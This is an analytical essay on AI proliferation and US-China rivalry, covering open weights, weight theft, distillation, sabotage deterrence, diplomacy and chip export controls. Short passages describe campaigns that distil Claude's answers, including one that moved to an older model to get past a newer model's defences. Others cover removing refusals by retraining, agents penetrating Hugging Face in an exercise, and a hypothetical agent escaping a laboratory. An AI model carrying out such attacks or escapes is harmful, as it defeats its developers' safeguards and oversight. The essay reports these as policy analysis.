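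Mistral gave up most of its control over Large 4 when it released the model's weights. Its licence requires a company to make an agreement with it before selling access to the model as a service, but a hostile government can ignore the licence. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, but someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to weaken those refusals. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can close the account of a customer who misuses it.

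A developer that keeps its weights closed has to protect them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways an attacker might steal weights and set out five levels of security. They designed the highest level to withstand the most capable states, and warned that reaching it would take years of further investment. The study is two years old, and outsiders can't easily check how much developers have improved their security since. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

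Such limits help because the file is large. A thief who copied Large 4 at a hundredth of a gigabit per second to avoid notice would need almost ten days instead of 2.3 hours, which would give the developer more time to detect the theft. But they do little to stop an employee who can carry the file out on a drive.

Stealing a model's weights also differs from learning the ideas behind it, because the weights are the finished product. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium. In work on the project that Hatz describes, Toby Ord doubts that even security as tight as the project's would keep key ideas about AI from rivals for long.

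### Distillation

Distillation uses only a model's answers, so a developer needs an account with the supplier rather than a way into the supplier's computers.

Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later named seven companies. Anthropic claimed that operators linked to Alibaba had over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

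Anthropic says the Alibaba operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then allegedly used these records to fine-tune three generations of its Qwen models. Written reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer.

Even 151 million exchanges contain little text compared with what pre-training requires. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they come to about 0.3 trillion tokens, or 2.4 per cent of the 12.5 trillion in the training estimate for Large 4. Alibaba would still have needed a capable model of its own to fine-tune and the chips to train it. But a small amount of good data can improve a model a lot, so the percentage doesn't measure how much Alibaba gained.

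American security agencies think the gain from distillation is large. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms, describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, and says it gave them much shorter development times and lower training costs. It also says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

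These claims come from a competitor and from agencies of a rival state, and China has rejected them. The published figures count exchanges and accounts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that they do not measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation. Fortune (2026) adds that the line between illicit distillation and normal industry practice is unclear. The American company Thinking Machines also reportedly used a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among others, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

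Suppliers can make distillation harder. Anthropic says Zhipu, another of the seven companies, tried to extract cyber abilities from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but turned to the older Opus 4.6 after finding Fable's defences harder to get past. Blocking accounts does not fully prevent distillation, because developers can also buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with a model.

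### Independent rediscovery

A developer can also reach the same level of ability without using another model's weights or answers. Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that the training data included no other model's answers, since any large collection of recent web text is likely to contain some.

Published research makes rediscovery easier. *Motif 3* describes its model's architecture, the size and make-up of its training data and the methods that kept training stable. By the same formula as before, the model's pre-training took about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the estimate for Large 4. Horowitz and Kahn also expect better algorithms to reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance, so a latecomer may need fewer chips than the leader did.

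Staying near the leaders is much more expensive than reproducing one model. Mistral borrowed 830 million dollars in March 2026 to install 13,800 Nvidia chips near Paris, according to IntuitionLabs. However, a developer that trains its own models has engineers who know how to train the next one.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models matched the best models after about three months on average. A year earlier, it had used a different method and estimated a lag of about a year. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, estimated a gap of four to eight months in its December 2025 trends report. These estimates predate Kimi K3 and Large 4, so they may not describe the gap in late 2026.

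A single figure for the lag can also hide large differences between tasks. Kimi K3 did far worse than the best closed models in the British and American test on a simulated network. In blind code comparisons run by the evaluation company Surge and published by Mistral, graders preferred Large 4 to three leading open models, but they preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78 per cent of cases.

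A model's usefulness depends on its developer's rules as well as its abilities. Tom's Hardware reports results from a test in which models find, reproduce and patch software flaws. The preview of Large 4 scored 82 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0 and Opus 5.5 scored 1. The two closed models declined some of the tasks, which probably explains their low scores, since Astra did much better than Large 4 on another cyber test, with 37 per cent against 16. A weaker open model may therefore be the best one available to someone the closed developers refuse to serve.

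Open models come from several countries and companies. At least five Chinese ones scored higher than the preview of Mistral's Large 4 on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If Mistral stopped publishing weights, a state that relied on them could switch to another developer's models.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Because of these differences, Horowitz and Kahn reject nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI policy. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, they argue, but AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, but Horowitz and Kahn think Chinese companies may eventually learn to make them. If open models that lag behind the best models are good enough for most business and military purposes, states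 will also have less reason to stockpile advanced chips.

The arithmetic for Large 4 supports only part of this. A state that uses a trailing open model doesn't need thousands of chips to train one, but it still needs thousands to run 100,000 agents. A state that adopts AI throughout its economy may want many more than that.

Horowitz and Kahn also oversimplify the nuclear case. If Kemp is right about centrifuges, control over materials was never enough to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Weak control over chips would then be a reason to study what states want more closely, rather than to ignore nuclear history.

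Hatz found similar objections to the analogy across the literature. AI has many civilian uses, private companies lead its development, software is hard to monitor, and governments do not agree on AI's risks as they did on nuclear risks after Hiroshima. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because its failures are instructive. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. States without frontier models could see an AI agreement the same way.

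Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, favour controlling chips because they are tangible and come from few suppliers. They admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful that inspectors could verify an agreement by concentrating on chips. The nuclear analogy therefore works best for training and large-scale use, which both require a lot of equipment, and worst for a file of trained weights.

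### Can anyone contain AI?

An AI model cannot be contained once its weights are public, because no government can recall every copy.

Copying a model keeps a state near the frontier only briefly. The developer of Large 3, for example, replaced it within eleven months of its release. The weights do not include the training data, the code or the lessons of failed runs, so they don't show how to make the next model. Gilli and Gilli made a similar point about stolen designs for fighter jets. Copied weights are more useful than a stolen design because they work immediately, but a state that relies on them has to keep copying to stay near the frontier. It therefore depends on other developers continuing to publish their weights, or on its spies continuing to steal them. Avoiding that dependence can be a reason to train a model at home.

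An old model may be good enough for a dangerous purpose, depending on the task. In a cyber attack, an attacker with last year's model may fall behind a defender whose newer model finds and fixes flaws first. The chemistry of a nerve agent, by contrast, doesn't get harder when better models appear. If a closed model became able to guide someone through making one, and open models caught up six months later, governments would have those six months to prepare. After that, anyone could permanently keep a copy of an open model with the same ability.

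Limits on chips would hardly help against a group that needs only a few answers, because it can manage with four chips. The group would still find it difficult to make chemical weapons in quantity, as Poor Toulabi described. Horowitz and Kahn also think it uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people the knowledge to make such weapons.

Unlike a group that needs a few answers from a model, a state that wants AI for its economy or armed forces needs recent weights and many chips. Its rivals keep improving their models, and it has many people and systems to serve.

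## Does rivalry explain the American and Chinese pursuit of AI?

The United States and China have most of the world's frontier computing power, and each treats the other as its main competitor, so strategic need and access could both explain why they pursue AI. Rivalry is part of the explanation only if it makes one of them do something it would not have done otherwise. The evidence for that has to come from what each government did, when it acted and what reasons it gave.

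### The security dilemma

A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten other states, because they have to guess at its intentions. If they arm in response, the first state feels less safe than before and arms further. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and when defensive preparations look like offensive ones. The purpose of AI preparations is very hard to judge, because the same data centre can serve a hospital or an army. It is less clear whether AI favours attack, since a model that finds software flaws helps both those who exploit them and those who fix them.

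A simplified version of Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race model shows how two cautious states can drive up each other's effort. Each state's effort is D + r × R, where D is the effort it would make without a rival, R is the rival's effort and r is how strongly the state responds to R. If D is 10 and r is 0.5 for both, and state A starts at 10, state B goes to 15. A then goes to 17.5, B to 18.75, and both approach 20. Half of their final effort is a response to each other. If r were 0.8, both would approach 50.

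Rising effort on both sides is weak evidence of rivalry, because the same result can occur in the model without it. If cheaper chips and better algorithms doubled D to 20 while r was zero, both states would again end up at 20, even though neither was responding to the other.

Better evidence of a security dilemma would be a jump in effort soon after a rival's advance, private discussions in which officials worry about the rival, or spending that makes sense only against a rival. The best evidence would be a state that slowed down because its rival had. Little of this evidence is available for AI. We mostly have public plans and speeches, which governments write to persuade people.

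### China's aims

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council wrote that the major developed countries were using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security. It added that China's own security situation had become more complex, so China had to seize the initiative. This reasoning fits a security dilemma, because the council cites other states' strategies as a reason for China's own.

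Most of the council's other reasons would apply even if China had no rivals. The nature of economic growth was changing, the population was ageing and the environment was under strain. The council also wanted AI for domestic control, to detect shifts in public psychology early and help maintain "social stability". The plan aims for a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It sets no comparable target for the armed forces, although it calls for civilian and military researchers to share results and resources.

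The plan also lists high-end chips among the things China lacked, five years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Fear of dependence therefore predates the restrictions, though they may have made it much stronger.

In August 2025 China's State Council (2025) issued its "AI+" policy, which mainly promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The policy mentions national security only briefly, including in a passage about disaster prevention and policing. A later plan for factories, which the Georgetown research centre CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for the government to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and build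 a leading open-source ecosystem.

These civilian documents don't show how much the Chinese military wants AI, since armed forces rarely publish their plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the broadcaster VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* gives no budget or date for that effort. The civilian documents do show that the government has strong economic reasons for pursuing AI, which would remain if the rivalry ended.

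### American aims

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race." In the preface, President Trump wrote that global competitors were racing to exploit AI and that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" was therefore a national security imperative. He also wrote of new industries and a revolution in how people work. In the White House (2025) announcement, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave prosperity as a reason alongside economic and national security, and said that the world should continue to run on American technology.

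| Aim | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Stronger national defence, and shared civilian and military research | Rapid adoption by the armed forces, and priority use of private computing power in an emergency |
| Economic | A core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | New industries, and exports of American technology |
| Status | The world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 | Global dominance, and the "gold standard" in technology |
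| Domestic | Better public services, and social stability | Benefits for American workers |

Rivalry is much more prominent in the American plan than in China's "AI+". But the American aim of dominance fits poorly with a strict security dilemma, in which both states would settle for being safe. Beijing cannot reassure Washington by promising restraint if Washington wants to be ahead for its own sake. Reassurance might work if Washington wants a lead because it thinks parity is dangerous, but only if American officials trusted what they learned about Chinese AI.

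In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and argued that the best protection against them was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials could make the same argument about American models, in which case each country would need to be ahead of the other to be safe.

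Some American measures are plainly military. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that in September 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. An army can also use drones against enemies other than China, so the new command is clearer evidence of a military motive than of a response to China.

The timing of the main plans only modestly supports the rivalry explanation. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017, two months before China's State Council issued its AI plan. Many observers think these defeats alarmed the Chinese government. But the matches also showed that the technology worked, which would have encouraged even a government with no rivals to pursue it.

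The 2025 publication dates are more misleading, because they make both the Action Plan and "AI+" look like quick reactions to a rival. Trump commissioned the Action Plan during his first week back in office, just before a cheap and capable model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek alarmed American investors, so that alarm did not prompt the plan. "AI+" came out a month after the Action Plan, but China's premier had announced it in March 2024.

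### The firms that built the frontier

Private companies built the most advanced AI models and pay for most of the equipment, whereas states built the first nuclear weapons. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, up 77 per cent from the year before, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Some of this spending is for ordinary cloud services and warehouses, but most of the growth is for AI.

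*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The same share of an economy of about 31 trillion dollars would be 124 billion dollars, and the four firms planned to spend almost six times that in one year.

Government AI budgets are hard to add up because much of the money is in defence, research and energy programmes that also pay for other things. The entire American defence budget is roughly a trillion dollars a year, and the government would have to spend nearly three-quarters of that on AI to match the four firms. China's "AI+" policy promises more fiscal support, long-term state capital and government purchasing, but gives no amounts.

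China's technology giants also moved first, investing heavily in AI well before the government set targets, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) wrote in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. The 2017 plan left companies the main role in choosing technical approaches and setting product standards, while the government would handle planning, policy support, security and regulation. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) describes private investment and official attention as rising together, so the plan probably added to an existing boom.

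Rivalry between states therefore cannot explain most of the early investment. Microsoft and Google would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry, and their race against each other can be mistaken for a national race against China. Governments followed firms into building AI, but they have led in deciding who may have it, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

A state's pursuit of AI is harder to identify than a weapons programme, which has an official budget and someone in charge. A state can pursue AI by permitting firms to build it, by buying what they make or by protecting them from foreign competitors and thieves. Buying a model for the armed forces is clearly a deliberate attempt to gain a capability. Permission is harder to classify because every government permits many things it doesn't particularly want.

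A government that permits AI development is pursuing AI if it knowingly accepts a loss or risk to get the capability. One that declines to regulate a dangerous model because China might otherwise pull ahead is pursuing AI because of rivalry, while one that declines because rules would hurt share prices has an economic motive. Trump has given both reasons. Frudd quotes him in November 2026 as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", and that he was open to reasonable regulation but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Either reason leads to light regulation, so it is impossible to tell from the policy alone how much each one matters.

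### What if superintelligence decided everything?

Rivalry would matter far more if the winner gained permanent control over everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give the winner that control. It would speed up all later military innovation rather than add one new weapon.

They distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most respects, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but could not escape nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could escape retaliation too, because AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop a counterattack.

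A state that expected its rival to gain such power would have a strong reason to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues forecast that states will sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects, starting with espionage and covert attacks that damage training runs. If these failed, a state might bomb data centres. A state might also sabotage a project for fear that its rival would lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attack would bring a devastating reply. They think MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' situation and could deter any of them from attempting a monopoly.

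Debs and Monteiro analysed attacks on nuclear programmes in terms of a rival's losses from letting the programme succeed (L) and its losses from attacking (W). Superintelligence would make L enormous, while covert sabotage might keep W small. On those assumptions, no state could safely finish a superintelligence project alone.

Both assumptions are doubtful. If the target blamed its rival for the sabotage and retaliated, W could be as large as in an ordinary war. A saboteur also needs to know which project is close to success, and counting chips will not reveal that. Destroying a data centre would delay a project, but a developer with copies of its model's weights elsewhere could continue on other chips. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the arrangement needs maintenance, and propose clear rules about escalation, data centres far from cities and ways for rivals to see into each other's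 facilities. The last measure would require states to cooperate with rivals they suspect.

The threat of sabotage could also worsen the security dilemma. A state that feared attack might hide its data centres or hurry to finish before its rival was ready. Either response would give the rival more reason to suspect it. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but China tested a bomb in 1964.

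It is uncertain whether either government believes that superintelligence would be decisive. Trump has said that the winner of "SI" wins, but his administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, so he may not have meant superintelligence in particular. China's "AI+" plan sets targets for adoption and does not depend on a single breakthrough. American agencies accuse Chinese firms of distilling American models, which a developer would do to catch up with the leader, whereas sabotage would stop the leader.

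### Critics of the race account

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can persuade governments to start one, neglect safety and treat possible partners as enemies. On their account, rivalry becomes a real motive once leaders believe in it, even though it began partly as a mistake. In the arms-race model, such talk raises r, so the same foreign programme provokes a larger response.

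The claim of a race also helps people with other goals, as in Sagan's domestic politics model. An AI company can tell officials that regulation would let China win. Bessent's argument about defence leads to the same conclusion. He also said that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, most of them Chinese, which was wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

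Others think the two countries are competing for different things. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states have gained power from general-purpose technologies more by spreading them through the economy than by inventing them first. China's "AI+" policy seems to follow that idea. If China wants AI in every factory while American firms want the best model, a faster Chinese rollout need not threaten the American lead, and each country can succeed without the other stopping.

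Defenders of the race account reply that China's ambition does not depend on American rhetoric. The State Council was already writing about first-mover advantage in 2017, eight years before the Action Plan. Hendrycks and colleagues add that no state can count on help from others, so each has to protect its relative power whatever its rivals intend. A government that wrongly dismissed the threat could lose far more than one that overreacted. China is also a serious competitor. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says it is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

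These replies answer the claim that the race is imaginary, but not the claim that leaders exaggerate it. Trump said in November that America was leading "by a lot". Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. If they believed this, they had room for some caution, yet they used the lead as a reason to press on. That fits a wish for dominance or profit at least as well as it fits fear.

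### What has come of the talks?

If mutual fear drives the two governments, learning more about each other's intentions should let them reduce their efforts. They have tried to talk since 2023, when Chinese and American leaders discussed AI's dangers at Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

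The two governments agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed under Trump until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, alarmed both governments. A technical advance therefore led the rivals to talk, contrary to the simplest version of the security dilemma. The danger came partly from people neither government controls. Bessent said in May that one purpose of a joint protocol was to keep such models from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

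Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session of the new dialogue in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington, and agreed to meet again by the end of November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Trade negotiators run the dialogue, which suggests that both governments also see AI as an economic matter, though they may simply have used the talks they already had.

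In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Paul Triolo, co-author of the 2018 essay on China's technology firms, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, each government would need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and probably appoint technical staff to do it.

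Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written text backs the statement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is broader and vaguer. It says Xi wanted the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

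Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The two armies give up little by pledging to keep humans involved in military decisions if neither wanted to remove them, so the pledge is weak evidence about whether talks can weaken the motive to compete.

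The dialogue could still make the rivalry less dangerous. A warning that an agent has escaped from a laboratory could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The two governments have announced nothing that would oblige either to train a smaller model, use fewer chips or let the other inspect a data centre.

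## What did restricting chips do to China's effort?

In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, while China's reasons for wanting AI remained. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether need or access drives a state's pursuit of AI. If China was pursuing AI mainly because chips were easy to buy, it should have scaled back once they became scarce.

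The chip restrictions are an imperfect test of whether need or access drives China's effort. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first restrictions, which gave governments and companies everywhere a new reason to invest in AI. There is also no identical country that kept its chip supply to compare China with. The restrictions may also have increased China's strategic need, because they showed that the US government was willing to cut off its supply.

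The answer also depends on whether one measures China's capability (the compute and models it has) or its effort (the money and political attention it devotes to getting them). A restriction can reduce capability while increasing effort.

### Why governments can control chips

Very few companies can produce a leading AI chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those on sale, and AMD is its main American competitor. Neither can manufacture the chips itself, so both rely on TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC relies on ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

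American export law covers chips made abroad if the factory uses certain American technology, and every advanced factory does. A chip TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can therefore need an American licence. Washington still needs help from its allies. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship an EUV machine to China since 2019, and the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of more equipment in 2023.

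Kemp thought export controls could not stop a state from building a basic centrifuge, because the design needs no rare materials or equipment. Advanced chips need both, but China has its own designer, Huawei, and manufacturer, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips on older machines. Limits on equipment may therefore matter more in the long run than limits on finished chips, because they determine how quickly Huawei can replace Nvidia.

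### Four years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has changed its rules repeatedly.

| Date | American decision | What Chinese companies could get afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and for equipment to make advanced chips | Nvidia's A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
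| October 2023 | A limit on total processing performance | Nvidia's H20, a much slower chip |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | No change, because BIS dropped it in May |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | No new H20s |
| July 2025 | A promise to grant those licences | The H20, though Beijing discouraged purchases |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the faster H200 | The H200, if both governments agreed |
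| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Less rented compute, if BIS enforces the rule |

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links between chips and kept selling. BIS closed this loophole a year later with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20's is about 2,400, but this understates how well it runs models because it has fast memory.

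In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled the export of some model weights as well as chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that, after protests from industry and allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026.

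President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to JD Supra, the new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which excludes Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that, among other conditions, sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

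The November 2026 rule deals with compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster explain that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American companies operating there can qualify for an exemption.

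### What China lost

Official chip sales to China fell sharply. Nvidia told investors that China had usually accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue, but that the share was in the middle single digits by early 2024. In March 2025, researchers at Epoch AI reported that China had 15 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and the United States had 75 per cent. They estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese owners have good reason to hide their machines.

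The gap between the two countries' models has changed less. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. With a fifth of America's compute, China would probably have fallen further behind if compute were all that mattered, but its developers also learn from published research and, according to American agencies, from distillation. There is no good estimate of the gap before the restrictions, because few people were comparing chatbots in 2022.

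DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a Chinese developer doing well with limited chips. DeepSeek reports training V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips that the first American rule had left legal. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula used earlier for Mistral's Large 4 gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the estimate for Large 4. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, partly to make up for the H800's slower links.

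V3 is weak evidence that controls fail, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that American companies had been allowed to sell to China. It does show that good engineers can offset part of a chip shortage.

Chinese AI developers have said that a shortage of compute hurts their work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while American laboratories could devote huge amounts to research.

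Companies that want state support have a reason to exaggerate a chip shortage, but Lin's explanation would account for the small gap between models. A developer short of chips may still train one good model, then have too few left to run it for many customers or test ideas for the next one. Comparisons of finished models don't measure either limitation.

### Smuggling and renting

Prices also reflect the scarcity. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about 900,000 dollars) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Chinese buyers can get restricted chips, but they pay heavily for them, and few could fill a large data centre this way.

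Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers bring into China. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

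Chipmakers have not always scrutinised their customers closely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes testimony about Megaspeed, a customer that American export officials were investigating. Teter said he had told Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. But he indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in South-East Asia about blocks on Megaspeed's wider network. The committee's Republican majority, which favours stricter controls, chose what to publish from the interview.

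Renting is legal in many cases and probably matters more than smuggling. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If both forecasts are right, about two-fifths of that compute would come through routes that controls on finished chips did not effectively cover. The November rule could remove much of the rented compute, although companies might respond by spreading their work across data centres that each stay below the limit, or by hiding who owns the customer.

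### What China spent

China's effort increased as its supply of American chips shrank. The Big Fund, the government's main chip investment fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. In May 2024, after two rounds of American restrictions on AI chips, it raised 344 billion, slightly more than in 2014 and 2019 combined.

Officials also created customers for Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new state-funded data centres had to use only domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones. That month, the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work. In December, Reuters reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

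Huawei's output has risen, but estimates of it vary. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

Some of Huawei's progress relied on TSMC. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had manufactured more than two million pieces of silicon that ended up in Huawei's AI chips, after intermediaries hid that Huawei was the customer. Each 910C uses two, so that was enough for about a million chips. Huawei's output figures for those years therefore overstate how well SMIC could replace TSMC.

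### Why did Beijing turn down American chips?

China's response when Washington eased the restrictions is better evidence of its motives than its spending is. Spending could have risen because domestic chips were the only ones available. A state motivated mainly by easy access would have bought American chips once they were on offer again.

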